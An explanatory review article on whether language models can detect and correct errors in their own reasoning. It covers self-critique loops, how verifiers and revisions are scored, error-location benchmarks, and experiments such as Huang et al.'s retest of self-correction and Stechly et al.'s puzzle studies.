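# Training language models to critique their own reasoning: effects on error detection and self-correction, and whether critique is separate from generation

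## What a model does when it critiques its own answer

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on the text before it. These models sometimes make mistakes when they solve mathematics problems, write code or answer science questions. In self-critique, a model examines its own answer, describes what is wrong with it and writes a new one. In *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, published in Communications of the ACM, Liangming Pan, a computer scientist at the University of Arizona, compared this to how people reach a first solution, look for feedback on it and revise it until it is right.

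Generation means producing an answer, usually with written reasoning. Verification means judging whether a given answer is correct and giving a verdict, which can be accept, reject or a score. A critique is a verdict plus a written account of what is wrong and where. A revision is the new answer that follows the critique.

### One problem, step by step

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes complete transcripts of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, working on problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. In one problem, Christina is buying gift bags for a party at $2 each. She has invited 16 friends and needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. The right answer is 16 × 0.75 = 12 bags, which cost $24.

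To generate an answer, the model receives the problem and a request to explain its reasoning and give the final number in a fixed format. GPT-3.5 wrote that a quarter of 16 is 4, so 12 friends will come, that 12 × 0.75 = 9 bags, and that Christina will spend $18. The arithmetic is correct, but the solution removes the absent guests twice by subtracting four people and then multiplying by 0.75, which already accounts for them.

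To give a verdict, a model reads the problem and the finished answer, and its output can be as short as one word. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to read a question and an answer and output "yes" if the answer contained flaws and "no" if it didn't. They could also turn the verdict into a score by dividing the probability the model gave to "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Huang and colleagues did not ask for a verdict on its own. Their second prompt was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. GPT-3.5 replied that it recognized a mistake, and it was right that its answer of $18 was wrong.

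After detecting an error, a good critique would locate it in the multiplication of 12 by 0.75 and explain that the solution had already subtracted the absentees. GPT-3.5 instead faulted the statement that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, which comes straight from the problem. It said the calculation should take the absentees into account, though the first solution had already done so twice. In the same paragraph, it then recalculated from the start, taking three quarters of 16, and got 12 bags and $24.

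For revision, the model receives the problem, its first solution and the critique, followed by a request to improve the answer using the errors found. The output repeated the critique almost word for word and gave $24 as the answer. The critique's verdict was right, but it put the error in the wrong place and explained it confusingly. The revised answer was still correct, so checking only the final number would have missed these flaws.

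Some methods skip the written critique. Saunders and colleagues distinguish conditional refinement, where the model receives the answer and a critique of it, from direct refinement, where it receives only the answer and a request for a better one.

The remaining step is the decision to stop. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, wrote the whole procedure as a loop:

$$y_0 = M(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, x)$$

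$$fb_t = M(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $x$ the problem, $y_t$ the answer after $t$ revisions and $fb_t$ the feedback on it. The three $p$'s are the instructions for each job, and the double bar means joining texts end to end. All three lines use the same network with different inputs. The last line includes the full history of answers and feedback, which is meant to keep old mistakes from coming back. The loop ends after a set number of rounds (at most four in these experiments) or when the feedback contains a signal to stop. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, similarly ended the loop when the model accepted the solution in its critique or when it ran out of rounds.

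Unless the process reaches its round limit, stopping depends on a verdict about the answer. A wrong verdict can leave an error in place, such as the $18 answer, or lead the model to change a correct answer to a wrong one. The second happens in another transcript, where Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5, and the model must find how much he spends in 30 days. GPT-3.5 first gave the correct answer, $75. When asked to find problems, it kept the right daily cost of $2.50 but multiplied it by 15, the number of two-day periods, and got $37.50. In a third transcript, about a sum involving sheep, the model begins its critique by apologizing for a mistake, then works through the problem again, reaches the same correct total and reports no problems.

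### Where the feedback comes from and where the checking happens

In all three transcripts, the model could use only its own parameters and the text in its context. Huang and colleagues named this setting intrinsic self-correction. Other set-ups add outside information, and *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts them by whether that information comes from code interpreters and other tools, search engines, correct answers, human comments or other models.

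The gift bag problem shows how much the source of feedback matters. A calculator would not help, since 12 × 0.75 is 9. An answer key would show that $18 is wrong but not why. A person or a stronger model could name the faulty step, but then the critique would no longer be the model's own. With an answer key, the model also no longer decides when to stop. Huang and colleagues point out that in some earlier studies the loop halted as soon as the answer matched the key, so the model could never change a correct answer to a wrong one. They also object that someone who has the key has little reason to ask the model.

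Set-ups also differ in when the checking happens. In the Christina transcript, it happens after the answer is complete, in response to a new prompt. *Enhancing reasoning accuracy in large language models during inference time* (2026) describes the same arrangement with a more neutral instruction. The same model is given its solution back and must look for logical flaws, missing steps and wrong assumptions, and state explicitly if it finds none.

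A model can also check its work within a single response, before it gives an answer. This is typical of reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of reasoning and then a final answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a thinking section enclosed in special markers, followed by the answer, and gives "Wait, I made a mistake!" as a typical sign of a check in the thinking section. If GPT-3.5 had written "wait, the 0.75 already covers the absentees" right after computing 9 bags, that one sentence would have contained the verdict, the location of the error, the explanation and the start of a repair, without a second prompt.

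A phrase like "Let me recompute" does not guarantee that the model checked anything. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) gives strict rules for labeling passages that contain such phrases. A passage counts as a real repair only if it exposes a wrong earlier belief and replaces it with a correct one. "Let me recompute... I still get 70" does not qualify, whether or not 70 is right, because the answer hasn't changed.

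### Two ways of training

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example texts. Developers adjust its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each next token of those examples, as *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) explains. To teach solving, they use examples that consist of a question, a written rationale and an answer. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) notes that human experts typically write the rationales. To teach critique, they give the model a question and a flawed answer as input and train it to imitate a critique of that answer. Saunders and colleagues trained their models to predict only the human-written part, so the models learned to write the critique rather than the answer being critiqued. The flawed answers in a fixed collection may look nothing like the model's own mistakes. To address this, Saunders and colleagues worked in rounds, in which they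 trained a model to answer, had people critique its answers, and trained again. Text that the current model produces is called on-policy.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no text to imitate. The model writes its own attempts, an automatic check rewards the correct ones, and training makes the rewarded kind of output more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024). Earlier reinforcement learning for language models relied on a reward model, a second network that scored each output; the new method puts a plain checking function $v$ in its place. The quantity to maximize is the average of

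$$v(x, y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ the output, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a reference copy, usually the model as it stood at the start. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that copy, and $\beta$ sets its weight. In a common variant, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, use, the model makes several attempts at each problem and training compares each attempt with the group. From each reward it subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts at the gift-bag problem end in $24 and earn 1, while six earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of about +1.73 and each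 wrong one about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, there is nothing to learn from.

The same method can reward a model for solving problems or for judging solutions. When the model solves a problem, the check compares its final number with the reference answer. To reward judging, Chen and colleagues gave the model a problem with one of its own solutions and compared its verdict with the true label. They used equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so a model that always replied "correct" would be right only half the time. Neither reward depends on whether the model locates or explains an error correctly, so GPT-3.5's critique of the $18 answer would have received the full reward for its verdict even though it blamed the wrong line.

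Developers often combine supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek alternated the two methods to build the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A related experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained without supervised fine-tuning, using only rewards for correct answers and proper format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the word "wait" suddenly became more common in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning during training, although no worked examples had taught the model to pause and review its earlier steps.

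### Whether checking should be easier than solving

Hopes for self-critique rest largely on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. The usual example is a Sudoku, where filling in the grid means trying many candidates against interacting constraints, while checking a completed grid means looking for a repeated digit in each row, column and box. Complexity theory has a formal counterpart in the class NP, which contains problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, even when no quick way to find them is known. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, add a reason that applies to plain facts. People recognize a name in a list more easily than they recall it, and a language model's verdict is typically a choice between two words, whereas its answer is a sequence of tokens that can go wrong at each one.

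The advantage depends heavily on the task. Jason Wei (2025) writes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a Sudoku is easier to check than to solve, that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that an essay full of factual claims takes more work to check than to write. The gift-bag problem seems to be like the addition, since there is no shortcut for confirming $24 and the natural way to check it is to solve the problem again.

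Stechly and colleagues doubt that the argument from complexity applies to language models. That argument concerns the number of steps an algorithm needs. If a model works by something closer to approximate retrieval of text it has seen, the number of steps a problem requires should have little effect on how well the model solves it or checks a solution.

A simpler objection is that one gap in knowledge can cause both failures. A model that misreads "per invited guest" while solving a problem may well misread it again while checking, and the wrong answer will then look fine. Saunders and colleagues ask whether a model that understood the flaw could have avoided it. Huang and colleagues ask why a model able to correct itself does not give the right answer at the first attempt. They also suggest that if the first prompt was well designed, asking for feedback adds no information about the problem,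 only text that may pull the model away from a good answer.

The strength of this objection depends on where errors come from. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, distinguishes mistakes the model lacks the knowledge to see from mistakes it misses because it doesn't use knowledge it has. A second look can't correct the first kind, but it might correct the other, and so might a change in training.

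### Two questions, and four meanings of "separable"

Two questions remain. The first is how prompting and training affect a model's ability to judge an answer and to locate, explain and repair its errors. The second is whether critique is a separate skill or just the ability to solve problems. This is hard to answer because researchers test for separateness in at least four ways, and a model could pass one test and fail another.

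Tsui places the same mistake, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continues. Only the label that marks the speaker changes. If a model corrects the mistake in the user's message but not in its own reply, it has the knowledge to correct it, but something about the setting keeps it from using that knowledge. This mistake is an injected error because an experimenter wrote it, whereas an own error is one the model makes unprompted. Tsui prefers injected errors here because a model that misses its own error may simply lack the knowledge to correct it.

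**Training one skill and testing the other.** Chen and colleagues train one copy of a model only to solve problems and another only to judge solutions, then test both copies on both tasks. If training on solving doesn't change how well the model judges, the two skills are separable in this sense. Training on judging might still affect solving, so each direction needs its own experiment.

If solving and checking were one skill, the best solvers should also be the best critics, and problems that are hard to solve should be equally hard to check. *Variation in Verification* (2025) varies the difficulty of the problem, the strength of the model that wrote the answer, and the verifier's own ability to solve. Saunders and colleagues compare answering, judging and critiquing on a common scale, partly to find out whether models can detect flaws they cannot describe. A correlation between solving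 and checking is weak evidence for a single skill, because larger models tend to be better at most tasks, including ones that have little in common.

Critique could be separate from generation in that the two use different parts of the network. As a model runs, each layer passes on a list of numbers called activations. Phan and colleagues insert an error such as 3 + 4 = 6 into a model's reasoning and collect the runs that still reach the right final answer. They average the activations over those runs and subtract the average over ordinary correct runs. The difference is a direction that may represent critique. Adding this direction to the activations while the model writes tests whether it affects error detection. Even if it does, solving may depend on the same direction. To show that checking and solving use different parts of the network, an intervention has to change checking without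 changing solving.

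## How error detection and self-correction are measured

A verifier can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. The true acceptance rate is the share of right answers it accepts, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Most papers call these the true and false positive rates, though some count "contains an error" as the positive result, which changes what the labels mean. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, depends on both rates and on how often the solver is right, so a poor verifier can have high accuracy.

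### Scoring a verdict

Suppose a solver answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. Verifier A accepts nearly everything, and verifier B is stricter.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 800) | 760 (95%) | 640 (80%) |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 200) | 150 (75%) | 40 (20%) |
| Correct verdicts (of 1,000) | 810 (81%) | 800 (80%) |
| Accepted answers that are right | 760 of 910 (83.5%) | 640 of 680 (94.1%) |
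| Verifier gain | 3.5 points | 14.1 points |

A wins on accuracy by one point, but a program that accepted every answer without reading it would also reach 80%. A user needs to know how far to trust an accepted answer. That is the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,w}$$

Here $a$ is the solver's accuracy, $t$ the true acceptance rate and $w$ the false acceptance rate. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines verifier gain as precision minus $a$. It applies to a procedure in which the solver keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the accuracy of the accepted answer approaches the precision, so the gain is the improvement over using the solver alone. Because B is stricter, the solver needs about 1.5 attempts per question with B, against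 1.1 with A. When Lu and colleagues ran the procedure on 144 pairs of solver and verifier, verifier gain predicted the real improvement, and did so better with ten attempts allowed than with three.

The argument depends on the solver having some chance of getting each problem right. If it always solves the same 80% of the problems and never solves the rest, more attempts will leave accuracy at 80%, because the verifier will eventually accept a wrong answer to each remaining problem. B's gain over the pooled answers would still be 14.1 points, even though accuracy hadn't improved.

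The generation-verification gap avoids this by filtering answers within each problem. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it, in slightly simplified notation, as

$$\text{gap}(S, V) = J(S_V) - J(S)$$

where $J$ is average accuracy, $S$ the solver, and $S_V$ the same solver after the verifier's scores have changed the weight of each possible answer. In the simplest case an accepted answer keeps its weight and a rejected one gets zero. In most of their experiments, Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each problem, asked for one verdict on each, dropped the answers with low scores and compared the accuracy of the rest with that of the full set. For the solver that always or never succeeds, this gap is zero, as it should be.

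They also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each problem by the maximum possible improvement, since a solver at 99% can gain at most one percentage point. If all problems in the example were equally hard, A would achieve 18% of its possible improvement and B 71%.

A system can also use verdicts to decide which answers to present as reliable. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 513 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro verified the answers. GPT-5.5 was right on 45.6% of all questions. Among the 52% that ended up in the high-confidence group, it was right on 59.0%, a gain of 13.4 points. The "gap" of 27.9 points in the same results is the difference in accuracy between the high-confidence answers and the remaining ones. In engineering, the high-confidence answers were less accurate than answers overall (31.2%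 against 40%), but that category had only 25 questions, so this may be chance.

Accuracy misleads even more when right answers are rare. If 1% of candidate proofs are valid, a verifier that rejects everything is 99% accurate but useless. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore limit the share of valid solutions a verifier may reject, for example to 5%, and compare verifiers by the share of invalid solutions they reject. They also calculate how many accepted candidates an expert must read for each valid one, which is 1 divided by the precision. With 1% valid proofs, that is about 79 for verifier A and 26 for verifier B, but B would reject a fifth of the valid proofs, which is over the 5% limit. Which verifier is better depends on whether losing a valid proof is worse than having an expert read more candidates.

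### Scoring a revision

A revision can turn a wrong answer into a correct one, turn a correct answer into a wrong one, or leave the answer correct or wrong as it was. Let $a$ be the accuracy before revision, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the revision fixes and $b$ the share of right answers that it breaks. The net change in accuracy is

$$(1-a)f - ab$$

Suppose a model corrects 30% of its wrong answers ($f$) and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones ($b$). If its initial accuracy is 50%, it gains 15 points and loses 2.5, a net change of +12.5. If its initial accuracy is 90%, it gains 3 points and loses 4.5, a net change of −1.5. Gains and losses are equal when initial accuracy $a = f/(f+b)$, which is about 86% here. In practice, $f$ and $b$ would probably also change with initial accuracy, since the errors a 90% accurate model still makes are likely to be harder to fix.

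The rate at which a model fixes its wrong answers means little by itself. Suppose a model ignores its first answers and solves every problem again, with the same 50% chance of getting each one right. On average, it will fix half of its wrong answers and replace half of its right answers with wrong ones, leaving its accuracy unchanged.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports all four outcomes for five models. On the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 went from wrong to correct on 12.75% of questions and from correct to wrong on 13.25%. Its accuracy fell only from 35.0% to 34.5%, although about a quarter of its answers had changed between correct and wrong. DeepSeek V3.1 went from wrong to correct on 7% of questions and from correct to wrong on 3.25%, so its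 accuracy rose by almost four points. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected about 20% of its initially wrong answers and changed 38% of its initially correct ones to wrong, while the figures for DeepSeek V3.1 were 11% and 8%.

### Design faults that inflate the results

Kamoi and colleagues, whose survey mainly covers work up to May 2024, attribute much of the early optimism about self-correction to how researchers set up their experiments.

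A method called RCI used an answer key to decide when to stop revising, a flaw that Huang and colleagues also criticized. This sets $b$ to zero, so the model in the example above that starts at 90% would appear to gain 3 points instead of losing 1.5. Another method, Reflexion, went further in one of its experiments and gave the model feedback on whether its answer matched the true answer.

A weak first prompt has a similar effect because it makes the first answer worse. Kamoi and colleagues found that some Self-Refine experiments gave the model unsuitable instructions or wrongly labeled examples for its first answer, but proper ones for the revision. Studies on removing toxic language often did not ask for harmless text until the revision. The improvement could then come from better instructions that the model could have had from the start. The same objection applies when the model can use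 a search engine only while revising, or when developers train the corrector more heavily than the solver.

The remaining fault is comparing methods that use different amounts of computation. One round of critique and revision takes three calls to the model, counting the first answer, so it should be compared with another method that uses three calls, such as sampling three answers and taking the most common one. If a solver had an 80% chance of being right on every problem, independently on each attempt, at least two of its three answers would be correct 89.6% of the time. Real solvers repeat their mistakes, so the benefit of voting is usually smaller, but a self-correction method that adds five points may still be worse than voting. Many of the surveyed studies did not make this comparison. Stav and colleagues also leave sampling and voting to future work, so their results address whether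 a second pass improves the first answer, but not whether it is the best use of the extra computation.

After setting aside experiments with these faults, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which a model corrected its own answers on general tasks by prompting alone. They allow for exceptions where checking is unusually easy. When asked to name several politicians born in New York, for example, the model can check each name separately. Their checklist also covers studies that report failure, which should have used strong prompts for the correction. They recommend measuring the quality of the feedback directly, because one cannot tell from final accuracy alone which part of the process failed.

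### Injected errors and own errors

Tsui uses injected errors because they can rule out missing knowledge as the reason for a failure. Experimenters also know where the error is and can show the same one to every model. A model's own errors differ from those of other models and come mostly from problems that are hard for it. If one model catches 60% of its own errors and another catches 40%, the second may simply make subtler errors.

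However, developers can only learn whether self-correction will help in use by testing a model on its own errors. An injected error may not resemble anything the model would write. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to PRMBench, a test made by having a language model insert mistakes into correct solutions. Also, whatever led a model to make an error may still affect the model when it checks its work, which doesn't apply to injected errors.

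Many tests use natural errors made by other models. These errors are realistic, and every critic sees the same ones. But a high score is evidence of skill at critiquing other models' work, and self-critique may be harder.

### Tests that ask where the first error is

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of error detection. It contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions, written by twelve open models, to mathematics problems ranging from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. The critic must give the number of the earliest step that contains an error, or −1 if there is none. In one problem, the task is to find an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then claims that the cosine of an angle equals the cosine of 180° minus that angle. The sign is wrong, so the right response is the number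 of that step. The critic has to find only the first error because later steps are hard to grade, since they may follow correctly from a false value.

Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the errors and could consult reference solutions. Three annotators had to agree on each solution. When the first three disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added up to two more, and they discarded the solutions on which three never agreed. This removed about 30% of the solutions, possibly including some of the hardest cases.

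Their annotations also showed that a correct final answer is an unreliable label for correct reasoning. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% of those to grade-school problems contained a faulty step, compared with 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sources. A verifier that rejects such a solution is right about the reasoning, but a test that checks only the final answer would count the rejection as a mistake.

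The ProcessBench score combines the critic's accuracy on faulty solutions, where it must name the exact step, with its accuracy on clean ones. It uses the harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,A_{\text{faulty}}\,A_{\text{clean}}}{A_{\text{faulty}} + A_{\text{clean}}}$$

On Omni-MATH, Llama-3.3-70B approved 90.5% of the error-free solutions but located only 28.2% of the errors. The ordinary average of these two rates is 59%, and their harmonic mean is 43%. A critic that never reported an error would have a harmonic mean of zero, even though it would approve every error-free solution.

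In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9 and GPT-4o scored 61.9. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) still ranks o1-mini first, ahead of a newly trained 14-billion-parameter critic that scored 75.8. Its comparison includes no frontier model from 2026, so it is a better guide to small trained critics than to the best current models.

Hard2Verify is a harder successor to ProcessBench. Pandit and colleagues gave 80 recent olympiad-level problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and experts graded all 1,860 steps of the resulting 200 solutions. They marked a step wrong if it was insufficiently justified or depended on an earlier mistake. On the same kind of harmonic mean, GPT-5 scored 69.7 at finding the first error. Llama-3.3-70B scored 2.5, compared with 58.0 on ProcessBench. The weaker critics failed because they approved almost every step.

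The wording of the task also affects scores. When Pandit and colleagues asked models to judge every step and identified the first error from those judgments, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 52.5 to 62.8, while that of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Differences of a few points between two critics may therefore reflect the prompt.

More recent work on Hard2Verify uses other measures. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each proof and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. This found about 90% of the wrong steps, a share they call recall. Their precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, which differs from the precision of accepted answers above. Each additional run can only add flags, so recall tends to rise and precision to fall. The 90% recall is therefore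 not comparable with GPT-5's 69.7, which also counts false alarms on clean solutions.

Nie and colleagues had GPT-5 mini judge whole solutions, and allowed it to reject at most 5% of the valid ones. On Hard2Verify, a single judgment caught 66.3% of the invalid solutions, a vote over many judgments caught 82.9%, and a method that first searches for possible errors and then checks each one separately caught 85.7%. On a set of research-level proofs, the three methods caught 0%, 42.6% and 60.0%. The single judgment caught none because it could only meet the 5% limit by accepting every proof. Nie and colleagues chose a relatively weak model to imitate problems beyond a model's reach, and stronger models might do much better.

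*AgentProcessBench* (2026) applies the same idea to agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. It tests 20 models, including GPT-5.2, on labeling each step of an agent's work and on finding the first error. The first-error score is the share of all runs that the critic judges correctly, and an error-free run counts as correct if the critic flags nothing. A critic that never flags an error therefore gets some credit, which it would not get under the ProcessBench score.

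*CatchBench* (2026) includes a task with only failed runs, in which the critic must name the step that decided the failure. The critic doesn't have to judge whether a run failed, so the task measures only how well it locates the error. GPT-5.5 named the right step in 45.2% of runs, and the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50% in repeated trials. The critics saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, which may have hidden some of the evidence. Even with this limit, they did better than a method that used only the structure of the run, which scored 21.1%.

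### Tests that score a critique by its revision

A critique can have the right verdict and a bad explanation, as in the gift-bag problem. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, measured how often this happens in CriticBench, an older test that scores a critique by its verdict alone. Human evaluators found that 81.3% of the critiques had the right verdict, but almost a third of those, or 26% of all critiques, were of low quality.

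RealCritic scores critiques by the corrections they lead to. The critic receives a question and a solution, writes a critique and then a corrected solution, and gets credit if the final answer is right. The questions come from eight sets, five of mathematics problems and three of multiple-choice questions, mostly on science. About half of the 2,093 supplied solutions are correct. Tang and colleagues took the wrong solutions from the strongest model that had failed on a question, because these contain more detailed reasoning. They took the correct ones from the weakest model that had succeeded, because these are more likely to include doubtful steps. In a separate self-critique mode, the model revises its own solutions, and its accuracy is compared with that of its first attempts.

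This method has the opposite weakness, since it would give full credit to GPT-3.5's confused critique in the gift-bag problem. A critic could also ignore the supplied solution and solve the problem again. Tang and colleagues adjusted the prompt and added a check to discourage this, but their baseline was 50%, the score for returning every solution unchanged. Beating it doesn't show that the critique contributed anything. A stricter baseline is the critic's accuracy when it solves the problems from scratch, and four of the six models scored below it. GPT-4o, for example, scored 55.1% when correcting supplied solutions and 58.6% when solving directly.

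The six models date from 2024, so the scores describe an older generation. The best critic, o1-mini, scored 65.6% on supplied solutions and was the only model whose own answers improved after self-critique, from 59.3% to 62.6% on average. Without two of the eight sets, its average would have fallen by about 3 points. On one of these, a set of school science questions called ARC, only 68.1% of its first answers were right, 20 points below Llama-3.1-70B. On the other, a set of college mathematics problems, it scored 20.1%, while every other model scored at least 40%. Both scores rose by about 20 points after self-critique. Such low first scores from a strong model suggest a problem with the first prompt or the answer format, so the improvement may again reflect a weak starting point.

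## What happens when a model without critique training is asked to check its answer

### The early claims and the retest of 2023

In 2023, several papers reported that language models could improve their answers by criticizing them, without further training. Self-Refine states that a model can often give useful feedback on its own output even when its first attempt is poor. In Reflexion, the model writes a reflection on each failed attempt and reads it before trying again. The paper compares these reflections to the signal that sets the direction of a network's updates during training. The RCI paper reported improvements of about 7% on GSM8K and 15% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

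Huang and colleagues retested such methods for up to two rounds of review, with and without an answer key to stop the loop. They tested GPT-3.5 on the full question sets and the other models on samples of 200 questions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| | First answer | Up to two rounds, with key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
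| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | – | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | – | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | – | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | – | 37.5 | 36.5 |

The large gain on CommonSenseQA with the answer key requires little skill at critique. Stechly and colleagues point out that on multiple-choice tests, even a very simple program will find the right option if it never repeats a rejected one. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so with two more guesses among the remaining four, such a program would fix half of GPT-3.5's errors and reach about 88%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 achieved.

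Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both lost the most accuracy on the same question set. The wrong options in that set are often related to the question, so a model looking for a fault in its answer can easily find another that seems plausible. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, but when it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right one with a wrong one than to correct a wrong one.

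Accuracy fell less when the review prompt was worded more neutrally. When told only to verify its answer and explain, GPT-4-Turbo lost half a point of accuracy on GSM8K, which is one question out of 200. The results show that review didn't help this model, but they are weak evidence that it hurt. Llama 2's accuracy still fell from 62% to 41.5% after two rounds of review with the same wording. None of the prompts raised either model's accuracy.

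Huang and colleagues also traced one of Self-Refine's gains to an unclear first prompt. The task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, and Self-Refine had raised the share of words used from 44% to 67%. The first prompt didn't clearly say that the text had to include every word. With one added sentence saying so, GPT-3.5 used 81.8% of the words on its first attempt, and Self-Refine's revision step then lowered this to 75.1%.

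Huang and colleagues compared voting with a debate among three copies of GPT-3.5, which is different from one model reviewing its own answer. A single answer was right on 76.7% of GSM8K problems. Debates that used nine responses in total reached 83.0%, while a vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%. The copies in a debate tend to converge on a common answer, and Huang and colleagues argue that debate helps because of this agreement, not because of the criticism.

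### Puzzles with an exact checker

Stechly and colleagues used puzzles for which a simple program, called a sound verifier, can check any solution without error. In the Game of 24, the solver must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph coloring, it must color the points of a network with a limited number of colors so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it must plan moves to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names of the actions and properties disguised. GPT-4 tried 100 problems of each kind, with up to 15 rounds of feedback. The table shows the percentage solved.

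| | First answer | GPT-4 critiques itself | Sound verifier gives only a verdict | Sound verifier names the first error | Up to 25 fresh attempts, checked by sound verifier | Vote among 15 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 42 | 6 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 44 | 14 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 72 | 42 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

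Performance on graph coloring collapsed because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate test of its verdicts, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings. In the self-correction loop, it therefore threw away correct colorings and kept revising until it ran out of rounds. Its verdicts were still right 72.4% of the time, because most of the colorings in the test were wrong.

GPT-4's critiques did further harm because they contained false claims. They cited connections that weren't in the network and misstated the colors of points. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes calculated correctly that an expression equals 24 and marked it wrong anyway. These errors compound because a false rejection makes the model try again, and a false critique then steers it away from the right answer. The false critique also stays in the prompt for every later round.

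The sound verifier changed the outcome because it never rejected a correct solution. Stechly and colleagues found that its feedback on wrong solutions hardly mattered, and that asking the same question again until the verifier accepted an answer worked about as well. They concluded that the gains come mostly from having many guesses and a reliable check. Blocksworld doesn't fit this conclusion well, because identifying the first error there raised the success rate from 60% to 87%, well above the 72% from 25 fresh attempts. Even GPT-4's own critiques helped, perhaps because its verdicts were more balanced on this task, where it rejected about 15% of correct plans and accepted about 19% of wrong ones.

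Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) returned to Blocksworld in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and a much more detailed critique prompt. For each move, the model had to look up what must be true beforehand, check whether it was true, and write down the state of the blocks afterward. On problems with three to five blocks, the share of correct plans rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when the model wrote five critiques of each plan and took the majority verdict. Replacing the model's verdicts with those of an exact checker gave 91.5%, so better verdicts could have added little.

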